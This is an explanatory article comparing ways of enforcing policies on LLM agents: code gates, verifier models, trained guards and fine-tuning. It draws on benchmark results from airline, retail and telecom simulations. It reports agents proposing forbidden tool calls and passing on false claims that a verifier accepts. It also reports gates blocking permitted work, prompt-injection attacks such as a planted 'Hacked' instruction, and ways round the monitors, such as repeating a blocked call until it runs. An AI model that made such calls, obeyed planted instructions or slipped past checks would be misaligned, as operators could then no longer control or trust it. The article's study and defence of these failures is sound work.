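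The exact rates therefore depend heavily on interpretation. The comparison between an agent with a gate and one without is more trustworthy, since both are scored by the same rules. However, a company ran the test on its own product, and the product's code remains private. The company has published the rules it enforced and those it used for scoring, so others can at least dispute its interpretations.

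### The cost of a proved gate

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted all 278 tasks once without a gate, once with a gate that only reported that a call had not run, and once with a gate that also gave the broken rule and a hint. Average task success was:

| | All tasks (%) | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telephone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
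| No gate | 72.7 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| Gate, bare denial | 68.9 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Gate, denial with feedback | 70.9 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 75.8 |

The loss with bare denials is statistically significant (p = 0.007). The smaller loss with feedback is not (p = 0.21), but this doesn't show that feedback eliminates the loss. The losses are concentrated in retail, where success fell by 7.9 percentage points even with feedback. In a repeat with the 4-billion-parameter model and four attempts per task, retail success fell by 11.9 points. Part of the reason may be a retail rule on how often an agent may modify an order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

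Without LeanGuard's gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the gate they executed none, because LeanGuard by design runs only the calls it has allowed.

The figure of 33 isn't directly comparable with the 234 breaches that NOMOS counted in 250 airline conversations, because the two studies used different models and counted breaches differently. Sankar and colleagues couldn't tell from the recordings whether a customer had consented, so they left out missing confirmations, the most common breach in the NOMOS tests. They therefore call 33 a lower bound.

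Even with feedback, few blocked actions later went through because the agent had met the missing requirement. The number was 48 of 526 (9.1 per cent) with feedback, compared with 34 of 620 (5.5 per cent) after a bare denial. Many of the other blocked actions should never have gone through. For example, agents for the telephone company often tried to use tools on the customer's own phone, which only the customer may operate.

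When a call fails because of one of its arguments, LeanGuard can also try nearby values and return the first it can prove acceptable. It found one for 88 of 252 such denials, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 18 cases, the alternative was to pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The customer might not want that, and the policy requires a new confirmation anyway, so the agent would still have to ask. The researchers ran this search only on recorded denials, so we don't know how it would affect live conversations.

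### When a gate blocks ordinary work

How much a gate hinders an agent depends on its rules and on the work. *NOMOS* also tested rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. The main defence is a rule that the agent may only act on targets the user has named, such as a payee or a channel. In a simulated bank, the rules cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5 per cent to zero. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

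In a simulated workplace chat, the success rate of attacks also fell from 70.5 per cent to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. People often ask a chat assistant to act on things it must first find, such as an article a colleague has posted. The rule can't distinguish a link the assistant found for a good reason from one an attacker planted. An airline's agent would have the same trouble with a customer who asks for "the next flight with a free seat", since it has to find that flight itself.

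Sankar and colleagues report a similar contrast on a second benchmark, DTap, where they let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent for attacks in which the user's own request was malicious, and from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent for ordinary tasks. It stayed at 75 per cent for the telephone company's ordinary tasks, which rarely require changing data.

### The rule must say what the policy means

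LeanGuard's theorem guarantees that the agent cannot cause a forbidden change only if the rules are correct, the gate's information is true and every consequential call passes through the gate. Any other gate depends on the same three conditions.

The fare rule in *NOMOS* is too broad. It blocks every call to `update_reservation_flights` on a basic-economy booking, including permitted cabin upgrades. The researchers checked which calls the rule would have refused in conversations that had ended successfully without a gate. It would have refused 15, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of those refusals would have been wrong. The other 11 calls may have broken another part of the policy, such as how the agent must present the price.

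Successful conversations will contain few forbidden flight changes, so this isn't the rule's overall error rate. But the researchers' hand-written rules contain the same mistake and also refused every one of these calls. A language model and the researchers found the mistake only when they compared individual calls with the full policy. A proof wouldn't have caught it either, because LeanGuard's theorem would also hold for a faithful Lean version of the wrong rule.

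Missing rules are harder to notice than faulty ones because the call goes through. Of the 40 retail breaches that remained with the gate, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One covers where a refund may go, and the other covers exchanging an item for an identical one. LeanGuard offers some protection, since a tool with no permit can't run. But once a tool has a permit, a call that breaks a forgotten requirement still goes through, as in NOMOS.

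Code that checks tool calls cannot enforce some rules. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instructions that 64 software projects give to coding agents. They judged that software could enforce 45 per cent of the rules by watching for particular actions or sequences of actions, but would have to inspect the contents of files to enforce another 38 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates.

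The same limit applies to harm caused by what an agent says. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded with LeanGuard in place, although it allowed no calls that changed anything in those attacks. The harm was in the reply, for example when an agent misstated the amount of a bill.

### The gate's information must be true

Both NOMOS and LeanGuard ignore the agent's own claims, so an agent that writes "the customer has approved this" doesn't satisfy the confirmation rule.

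Timing can still cause errors. A booking might change between the check and the call, or the agent might repeat a payment that went through because it never received a reply. LeanGuard ties each decision to a particular version of the data. It also records each call before running it, and from then on treats a one-time action as used, even if the result never arrives.

Consent is the weakest point, because it begins as ordinary conversation. In LeanGuard's design, the customer confirms on a trusted screen that shows the exact action and its details. The theorem then covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists. In the experiments, however, a separate language model replaced the screen and read the dialogue to judge whether the customer had confirmed, and the proof doesn't cover that judgement. Sankar and colleagues found some errors, including an approval that omitted the customer's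 price limit. An airline could avoid much of this with a real "Confirm" button in its app, which would create a record that a program can check, though customers on the telephone would still have to agree in words.

### Nothing may go around the gate

The τ²-bench airline easily meets the third condition because its agent can act only through 14 tools with narrow purposes. But a coding agent usually has a general tool for running commands, and a single call to it can set off many actions that a check on the call doesn't detect.

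Zheng and colleagues compared three systems that check prompts or tool calls with their own system, ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, the core software that programs rely on to open files, start other programs or use the network. They took 38 rules from real projects and recorded a coding agent at work 190 times. The agent broke a rule in 114 of the recordings. ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, while the other three systems detected between 34 and 40 per cent. All four did about equally well on direct violations. Almost all of the gap came from indirect violations, which resulted from a call that looked acceptable.

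ActPlane still missed more than a fifth of the violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless recordings. Most of these errors came from the rules, which a language model had written too narrowly or too broadly. After one round of corrections, detection rose to 94.7 per cent, but the researchers tested the corrected rules on the same recordings that had exposed the faults. Monitoring the whole system closes off routes around a gate, but it doesn't make the right rule easier to write.

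The airline's easiest protection is to keep the set of tools small. If the assistant has no general-purpose tool and no login to the booking database, it can make changes only through tools that the airline has chosen to guard. Each new tool, including one that another team adds for a different purpose, needs its own check before the assistant can use it.

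## Can a second language model check the tool calls instead?

Sankar and colleagues wrote the τ²-bench policies in Lean, but they covered only the rules that software can enforce on tool calls. To cover rules that depend on what a customer means, other researchers rely more on a verifier model, a second language model that judges whether a proposed tool call obeys the policy.

### Rules that need judgement

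Suppose the Monday passenger bought travel insurance with her basic-economy ticket that covers cancellation because of illness. She writes that her father is in hospital and she needs to fly on Tuesday instead. The assistant explains that it can't change the flight but can cancel the booking and refund $180 to her card, and asks whether to go ahead. She replies, "That would be fine, but is there really no way to move it?"

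Most people would see that she hasn't agreed yet, but a program that searches for words such as "yes" or "fine" would probably count her message as consent. The assistant repeats that it can't move the ticket, and she answers, "OK, do the first thing then." Now she has agreed, although her message contains neither "yes" nor "cancel", and only the earlier messages show what "the first thing" is. The assistant would send the same call after either message, `cancel_reservation` with the same booking number.

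Her reason is harder to judge because insurance against illness may or may not cover a parent's illness. A language model can compare any reason a customer gives with the wording of the rule. But if the policy doesn't specify whose illness counts, the model has to choose an interpretation, and it may choose a different one for the next customer. The airline would do better to decide such cases once and write the answer into the policy, or to pass them to staff.

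Kang and colleagues went through the airline policy by hand and listed 43 separate requirements. By their count, a program that sees only the tool call could check 14 of them, and the other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Counting all 29 overstates the need for a language model, because ten of them, including the ban on changing basic-economy flights, need only a lookup, which a gate with access to the database can do itself. The remaining 19, or 44 per cent of the total, depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said.

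### How PolicyGuard checks a call

To prepare PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues released in June 2026, GPT-5.4 sorts the airline's tools into those that change the database and those that only read it. For each tool that changes the database, it turns the policy into a checklist, and a further pass corrects mistakes by checking the list against the policy. The checklist for booking a flight includes searching for flights, offering insurance, and getting the customer's "yes" after a full summary.

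When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the software holds the call and sends it to the verifier with the policy, the checklist and the conversation so far. The verifier marks each checklist item as met or not met and returns "pass" or "block". If it returns "block", it adds one to three sentences about what is missing, which the agent receives in place of a tool result. Calls that only look something up run without this check.

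If the assistant tried to cancel after the passenger's first reply, the verifier should mark the confirmation as missing and return an instruction to answer her question and ask again for confirmation. After her second reply, the verifier should allow the same call.

Kang and colleagues compared the generated checklist with their 43 requirements and found 34 stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. The missing one was the rule that a passenger can't change cabin after flying part of the trip. The checklist also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. Because of such errors, the verifier also receives the original policy, and may pass a call that fails an item if the policy doesn't require that item. In a test without the policy text, where any unmet item forced a block, the verifier blocked 60.1 per cent of state-changing calls instead of 44.1, and success on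 tasks that required a change fell from 44.2 to 28.8 per cent.

### Why the call alone is not enough

Kang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for reading the conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and Y equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Write p for the probability that Y = 1 given both H and A. A guard that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and pays a penalty of $(Y - g(A))^2$. The smallest average penalty it can achieve is

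$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid A)].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the whole history. The second is the amount added by ignoring the history, and it is zero only if identical calls always have the same chance of being allowed.

Suppose half of all calls to cancel the passenger's booking follow a clear agreement and half follow a question like her first reply. With the history, p is 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. Without it, the best possible score is 0.5 for every call, and the penalty is 0.25. A guard that has to answer yes or no without the history will be wrong half the time, however it is coded.

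The theorem shows what information a guard needs, but not that the guard must be a language model. The gates in *NOMOS* and LeanGuard keep a record of earlier events, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. Their difficulty is turning a customer's words into a reliable entry in that record. The theorem also assumes that a guard with the full history makes the best possible use of it, which a verifier model may not do.

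### Better refusals

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks with three agents, using the same model as agent and verifier each time. They compared it with ToolGuard, the code guards by Zwerdling and colleagues. The share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts was:

| | No check (%) | ToolGuard (%) | PolicyGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
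| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

In 24 of the tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 correctly in every attempt, up from 18, 23 and 18 without it. On the other 26 tasks, which require the agent to change something, GPT-5.4 succeeded consistently on only five and Gemini on only six, with or without PolicyGuard, while Claude went from 13 to 15. So almost all of the improvement came from refusals. That is what the airline wants for its fare rule, but PolicyGuard did little for customers with a legitimate request.

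ToolGuard hurt two of the three agents because it blocked too many permitted changes. This is evidence against one set of code guards, and others could do better.

The gains are very small outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4, consistent success rose from 59.6 to 60.5 per cent in the shop and from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent at the telephone company, an increase of one task out of 114 in each case.

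Some of the benefit might come just from checking each call a second time. To test this, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist. Its consistent success on the airline tasks rose from 46 to 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent with the separate verifier. The eight-point difference is only four tasks, but it suggests that a fresh instance of the same model catches some errors that the agent misses when it reviews its own calls.

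The verifier also makes mistakes. In one conversation, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and Gemini blocked the call because the answer wasn't just the word "yes". The agent had completed that task in all four attempts without a verifier, but succeeded only once with one.

### Advice before the agent goes wrong

A check on state-changing calls comes too late if the agent has already skipped a step, and some tasks involve no such call. At the telephone company, for example, the agent often has to find out why a customer's phone has no service, tell the customer which setting to change, and check that the change worked. The customer operates the phone, so PolicyGuard's verifier may have nothing to check.

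The same three researchers built *PolicyGuide* (August 2026) for this kind of work. GPT-5.4 first turns the policy into a graph of steps, with 158 steps for the airline and 127 for the telephone company. Each step states an action and the condition that completes it. Before the agent answers a customer's message, the verifier goes through these stages:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds where each one stood in the graph after the previous message.
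2. Starting there, it checks whether the conversation and tool results satisfy the step's condition. If they do, it moves to the next step.
3. At the first unfinished step, it stops and writes advice telling the agent what to do next.
4. Ordinary software stores the new position, so that the next check doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

For the Monday passenger, the advice might first be to look up the booking, then to refuse the flight change, then to ask why she wants to cancel. The graph would allow the cancellation only after she had clearly agreed.

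The results for GPT-5.4, again as the percentage of tasks completed in all four attempts, were:

| | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telephone | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

The telephone gain is by far the largest, and the retail gain could be due to chance. This pattern fits the policies, since 27 of the telephone company's 50 requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with two of the airline's 43 and one of the shop's 28.

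Neither the graph nor the second model was enough alone. On a subset of 40 telephone tasks, GPT-5.4 consistently completed 25.0 per cent without help, 32.5 per cent with the graph in its own prompt, and 35.0 per cent with a verifier that had the policy but no graph. With both, it completed 67.5 per cent. On the shop tasks, giving the agent the graph without a verifier lowered consistent success from 57.5 to 35.0 per cent.

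Two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of steps in the 40 telephone tasks and used them to check four attempts at each task for skipped steps. With PolicyGuide, 142 of the 160 attempts ended correctly, but only 90 also followed the required order. The unaided agent did both in 28 attempts, and the agent with PolicyGuard did both in 21.

The airline graph that GPT-5.4 wrote also worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as both agent and verifier. Consistent success rose from 72 to 78 per cent for Claude and from 48 to 68 per cent for Gemini. Claude also reached 78 per cent with PolicyGuard. The researchers didn't test graphs written by other models.

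For the fare rule, though, PolicyGuide has a serious weakness. If the agent proposes a change that the graph hasn't authorised, the software stops the call and the verifier gives new advice, but only once per customer message. When the researchers forced an agent to repeat a stopped call ten times at each of 13 points in recorded conversations, all 130 repeats went through. An agent that ignored the advice could still move the passenger to Tuesday. PolicyGuide also lets calls through if the verifier crashes. Even in normal use, GPT-5.4 and Gemini consistently refused in only 22 of the 24 airline tasks that called for refusal under PolicyGuide, compared with all 24 under PolicyGuard.

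The researchers describe PolicyGuide as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee", and advise against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. They say much the same about PolicyGuard.

### What the second model costs

PolicyGuard adds only about one cent to the cost of each airline conversation with GPT-5.4. Model fees for 200 conversations were $13.08, compared with $10.83 without the verifier. The delay is more noticeable, with the average conversation rising from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds with GPT-5.4 and from 67.5 to 112.3 seconds with Gemini.

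*NOMOS*, which proposes a rival method, reports a somewhat larger delay. It tested its own version of PolicyGuard on 250 simulated airline conversations. They took 37.1 seconds on average, 74 per cent longer than the 21.3 seconds with the *NOMOS* code gate, and the verifier ran 347 times. The researchers had a reason to make PolicyGuard look slow, but Kang and colleagues themselves measured increases of 40 to 66 per cent over an agent with no check, so the two results aren't far apart.

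The rival test also found no clear difference in task success. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on 38.0 per cent of tasks with the verifier and 32.0 per cent with the gate, a gap that chance could explain. The figure fell to 16.0 per cent when the researchers used a model running on their own computers as the verifier, which matters for a company that can't send its customers' conversations to an outside provider. When Kang and colleagues used a smaller commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, consistent success fell less, from 58 per cent to 52, and the delay nearly disappeared.

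PolicyGuide costs much more because its verifier runs before every reply and writes out its reasoning at length. Per conversation, the verifier ran 7.4 to 11.5 times and added $0.34 to $0.56 in fees. Conversations took 5.45 to 5.78 times as long. In the shop, the average rose from 34.6 to 193.6 seconds, about 20 extra seconds each time the verifier ran. An airline with 10,000 conversations a day would pay about $4,000 a day for PolicyGuide and a little over $100 for PolicyGuard. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a long troubleshooting procedure, but it's hard to justify for a ban on changing one kind of ticket.

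### Small verifiers trained for the job

A verifier can be a small model trained for the task. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to recognise policy breaches. Their model, PolicyGuard-4B, is unrelated to the PolicyGuard described above. Their benchmark has about 60,000 examples, each pairing a rule with a record of an agent's actions on a website. A typical rule forbids clicking "Delete" before a confirmation step.

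The trained model classified 90.1 per cent of test examples correctly, compared with 69.0 per cent for the same model before training and 89.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. It took 22.5 milliseconds per example, while Claude took more than a second. When Wen and colleagues left one kind of website out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy still averaged 90.8 per cent. The rule is part of the model's input, so an airline could revise its policy without necessarily retraining the verifier.

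General safety filters were no substitute. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, trained to detect harmful content, scored between 42 and 58 per cent, and some Llama Guard versions gave nearly every example the same label.

The 90 per cent figure, however, overstates how well the trained model detects breaches. The model made 1,091 errors on 12,000 test examples, and 90.3 per cent of those errors were missed breaches. If breaches are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark, the model missed about one in five. Its common errors included overlooking missing confirmations and limits that an agent exceeds gradually, such as a total budget. The labels are also imperfect. Another language model wrote most of them, and human reviewers agreed with 89.8 per cent of the 287 they rechecked.

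In a live test, the small verifier stopped 72 per cent of the forbidden actions that a web agent proposed. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.20 to 16.33 per cent. Those percentages match five and eight successes in 49 tasks, so the sample may have been small. More fundamentally, even a quick and fairly accurate verifier can't make a weak agent complete its work. The examples consist of clicks and typed text on websites, so they don't test whether a small model can tell when a customer has agreed to something.

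### Errors that the agent and the verifier share

Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden change in 5 per cent of requests and the verifier misses 5 per cent of forbidden changes. If their errors were independent, one request in 400 would end in a breach. But the requests that confuse the agent may also confuse the verifier, especially if both are the same model reading the same conversation. If the verifier misses half of the forbidden changes that this agent proposes, the breach rate rises to one in 40.

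Kang and colleagues found two such errors when they examined calls that the verifier had wrongly passed. In one, Claude as verifier accepted a claim by Claude as agent that a gift card would cover a fare difference. In the other, Gemini did the same with a claim that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, so the database didn't change, but the software would have accepted a change to a basic-economy ticket.

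The verifier's instructions already limit it to facts confirmed by tool results, which helps against customers who make things up. When simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT-5.4 refused consistently in 87.5 per cent of the tasks with PolicyGuard, compared with 75.0 per cent without it. But an attacker might also plant text in the tool results, which both models read. Kang and colleagues tried this with a note saying that an administrator had approved the account. State-changing calls got through in 2 of 96 attempts with PolicyGuard, neither apparently caused by the note, and in 11 of 96 without it. They caution that the result holds only for the note they tested, because the verifier's instructions don't distinguish a genuine database field from a sentence hidden beside it.

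The two models can also misread the policy in the same way. If both take the cabin-change clause to mean that a passenger may upgrade and then change flights, the verifier will approve those changes when the agent proposes them. Using models from different companies might make shared misreadings less likely, but Kang and colleagues always took both from the same company.

For the fare rule, the airline can avoid most of this risk by also running a code gate and executing a call only if both the gate and the verifier approve it. The verifier could still wrongly block a permitted change, but its approval alone wouldn't let a forbidden one through. The airline would still rely on the verifier to judge whether the passenger had agreed to cancel, with no second check unless it gave her a confirmation button.

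## When is checking tool calls better than training the rule into the model?

Code gates and verifier models check tool calls, so neither would stop the assistant from telling a passenger that her basic-economy ticket allows changes. Training could prevent this because the same weights produce the assistant's replies and its tool calls. A trained rule also needs no extra software or second model at run time, and it may hold in situations that nobody listed in advance.

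### A trained rule in unfamiliar settings

The best evidence that a trained rule can generalise comes from work on prompt injection. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey the operator and the user but ignore any instructions inside the data it reads. They built 19,157 preference pairs from ordinary questions and fine-tuned the model on them with DPO and LoRA. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contain the word "Omelette" followed by "What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected one discusses yoga.

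The training data were generic questions and answers, but the training also made the model more resistant to planted instructions when it used tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads, the rate at which the agent carried them out fell from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. In another test, the planted text was an instruction to print "Hacked", and the attack's success rate fell from 95.7 to 0.5 per cent. Checking tool calls couldn't have stopped that attack, because it involves no tool call. Training took seven hours on eight graphics cards, and the trained model runs no slower than the original.

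An earlier version of the method shows that such training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *SecAlign* (2024) always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model this way, its success rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. They found that part of the problem was that the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which for an agent is often the user's request.

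They fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data and using the model's own answers as training text. Success on ordinary tasks then rose to 84.5 per cent, well above the original model's rate, and they can't fully explain why. On Qwen3.6-27B it fell slightly, from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. An airline that trains its assistant on example refusals should also check for shortcuts. If every refusal follows the word "Tuesday", the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees that word.

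### Training on a whole policy

An airline has many rules besides ignoring planted instructions. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to train entire policies into a model, which they call internalisation, mainly to reduce cost. The policy makes up about 35 per cent of the input in τ-bench, and some companies' policies run to about 50,000 tokens. After internalisation, the prompt contains only a short identifier for the policy, which shortened the input by up to 97.3 per cent.

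They generated artificial policies whose difficulty they could control. In the main tests, each policy defines five tasks, and each task needs five arguments that the agent must work out from the rules. The rules nest conditions one to three levels deep. For an airline, a refund that depends only on the fare would have a depth of one. If it depended on the fare, then on whether the customer had insurance, then on the reason for cancelling, the depth would be three.

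Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training. The simpler one fine-tunes the model on 1,000 to 30,000 complete task runs with the correct reasoning written out. The other adds a stage before this. A language model sorts the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour and conditions, and writes training text for each kind: paraphrases and questions for the facts, exemplary replies for the behaviour, and worked scenarios for the conditions. The agent's model first learns to predict all of this text, much as in pre-training, and then trains on the task runs. With 30,000 task runs, the percentages of tasks completed were:

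| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, policy in the prompt | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, task runs only | 98 | 59 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, both stages | 99 | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B, policy in the prompt | 82 | 62 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B, task runs only | 78 | 42 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B, both stages | 80 | 57 | 47 |

Training Qwen2.5-32B on the policy worked far better than putting the policy in its prompt, but this model could hardly use the policy in its prompt at all. Qwen3-32B could, and for that model the prompt worked slightly better than the best training at every depth. Still, at a depth of three, the trained Qwen2.5 scored 85 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for Qwen3 with the policy in its prompt. So training can do more than bring a weak model up to the level of a better one, and it's surprising that Qwen3 did no better with training than with the prompt. Each figure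 comes from a single training run.

Training also needed a lot of data. With 1,000 task runs and no earlier stage, neither model completed more than 4 per cent of the tasks. Adding the earlier stage raised Qwen2.5 to between 36 and 57 per cent with the same number of runs, but an airline would still have to produce 1,000 correct examples with their reasoning.

The gains were much smaller on τ-bench, which is closer to real work. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 27.0 per cent of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 282 of its own successful runs, and 28.7 per cent after both stages. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes in 115 tasks, so the final improvement over the prompt is probably two tasks. Liu and colleagues also gave the agent each request in full instead of having it talk to a simulated customer, so the test doesn't show whether a trained model would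 wait for the customer's "yes". All these scores measure completed tasks, so we don't know how often the trained models broke a rule.

### When the airline changes its policy

The worst results came when the policy changed. After Qwen3-32B had learned a policy with conditions three levels deep, Liu and colleagues replaced that policy with a different one and tested the model. It completed 5 to 8 per cent of the tasks when it had been through both stages of training, and at most 2 per cent when it had been trained only on task runs. The untrained model, with a policy in its prompt, completed 53 per cent. When the new instructions overrode only part of the learned policy, the model trained in both stages still completed only 25 per cent.

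More training on task runs also made the model worse at answering questions about the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the untrained model scored 76 out of 100. After both training stages, it scored 59 with 1,000 task runs and 13 with 30,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model memorises how to solve the tasks without understanding the rules. An assistant trained this way might handle bookings well but fail to explain the fare rules to a customer. Worse, it might keep applying old rules after the airline puts new ones in its prompt. The model's score on a standard instruction-following test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

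The airline could instead train a new LoRA correction for each version of the policy, and the computing would be fairly cheap. Training Chen and colleagues' model took 56 hours of graphics-card time, or about $220 at an assumed $4 an hour. PolicyGuard's verifier would add about that much in model fees in two days at 10,000 conversations a day. Most of the expense would be writing new examples and retesting the model. Editing can work with fewer examples, as ProFS did for toxic language, but nobody has shown that it can replace a company's policy.

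Revising a gate takes less work than retraining the model. Compiling the airline policy with *NOMOS* required 40 calls to a language model, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model and had no fees with an open-weight model run on the company's own computers. Someone still has to check the resulting rules for errors like the faulty fare rule in that system. But if only one rule changes, a programmer can change one condition and test the calls it affects.

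A gate also keeps working when the company switches to another model, whereas fine-tuning has to be redone. *NOMOS* compiled its airline rules with Gemma 4 and then applied them to Llama 3.3 70B. They cut the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent, although the second figure is only two calls out of 28.

### Access to the model

The airline may not be able to train its model at all. If the model is closed, the airline can't edit its weights and can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. A gate that checks tool calls doesn't require the ability to edit or fine-tune the model.

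Some providers do offer fine-tuning. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested whether training a model on harmless agent tasks, such as using websites or writing code, would weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

After training, all five models completed more harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 2.4 to 22.4 per cent on ordinary web tasks, but it also completed 61.9 per cent of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8, and its refusals fell from 31.8 to 7.9 per cent. Gemini completed 77.8 per cent of harmful coding tasks, up from 50.2, and refused 3.2 per cent, down from 19.9.

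Some of this increase reflects greater skill. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks after training (12.7 per cent, up from 3.2) but completed four times as many, presumably because it had become able to finish them. GLM-4-9B also refused slightly more web tasks. On the coding tests, however, the training reduced refusals in all five models, though for GPT-4o-mini only from 40.1 to 37.0 per cent.

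A simple remedy is to set the opening words of each reply. When Hahm and colleagues made every reply from the trained Llama model begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. They then had a language model propose better openings and kept the one that best balanced refusals against success on ordinary tasks. This raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while ordinary success fell by less than two points.

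These tests used plainly harmful tasks, so they don't show whether an assistant would also become less strict about fares. But an airline that fine-tunes its assistant only on successful bookings gives it no examples of declining, so it should include refusals in the training data and repeat its safety tests afterwards. A gate that checks tool calls would still apply the same conditions after the training.

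### Lowering the chance or checking the call

Let V be the event that the agent proposes a forbidden call. The chance of a breach on one request is

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(V)\,P(\text{the call runs} \mid V).$$

Training the agent makes it less likely to attempt a forbidden call, while checking its calls makes it less likely that such an attempt will get through. If the check is correct and covers every route to the database, no forbidden call will get through.

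The difference matters most when someone is trying to make the agent misbehave. Chen and colleagues also attacked their trained 70-billion-parameter model with a program that uses the model's own weights to search for effective wording. In the test that tries to make the model print "Hacked", the attack succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent on the model without that training. Repeating the attack requires the model's weights, but anyone can download those of an open model. *SecAlign* says its method is not sufficient on its own. A correct gate on the booking tool would block every forbidden call, even though better wording could make the model produce more of them.

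A gate can also record each refusal and the rule that triggered it. When a trained model declines a request, the airline can read the model's explanation but can't be sure which rule, if any, caused the refusal.

### Training the checker

Training can also lower the second factor. In *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026), Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs trained a separate guard model to judge an agent's tool calls, without changing the agent's weights.

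They worked in simulated businesses whose databases software can reset. Rules came from templates for ten kinds of restriction, such as time windows, limits on amounts and approval by two people. A typical rule says that no transfer may exceed $500. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote requests designed to lead to a forbidden or a permitted call.
2. Claude Sonnet 5, as the agent, proposed a call without having seen the policy.
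3. Software ran the call in a copy of the database and recorded the result. A language model then labelled the call, and a program checked it against the rule.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the guard, Qwen3-14B, on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted calls, including some that it had misjudged.
5. Attack strategies that had worked went into an archive for the next round.

The guard judges each call using the customer's request, the call itself, the policy and the visible state of the database, but not the result of running the call. Every forbidden call in the tests used a tool that the policy permits, so the guard had to check the arguments and the data. The airline's rule is similar, because `update_reservation_flights` is a legitimate tool for other fares.

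The main test had 535 episodes that aimed at a forbidden call and 535 harmless ones. All came from new scenarios of the same general types as the training scenarios. The results after ten rounds were:

| | Forbidden call ran (%) | Harmless request refused or blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.50 | 0.00 |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.77 | 8.79 |
| Agent without the policy, plus untrained guard | 19.63 | 3.55 |
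| Agent without the policy, plus Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47 | 5.23 |
| Agent without the policy, plus trained guard | 8.22 | 7.48 |

The trained guard achieved its 8.22 per cent with an agent that had never seen the policy and broke it almost every time. An airline would use the guard and also give its agent the policy. If the guard missed the same share of forbidden calls from an agent with the policy, and the two made their errors independently, a forbidden call would run in about 1.2 per cent of such episodes, though shared mistakes would probably make the real figure higher. Together, the two would make errors on about 16 per cent of harmless requests if those errors were also independent. Shang and colleagues did not report results for this combination.

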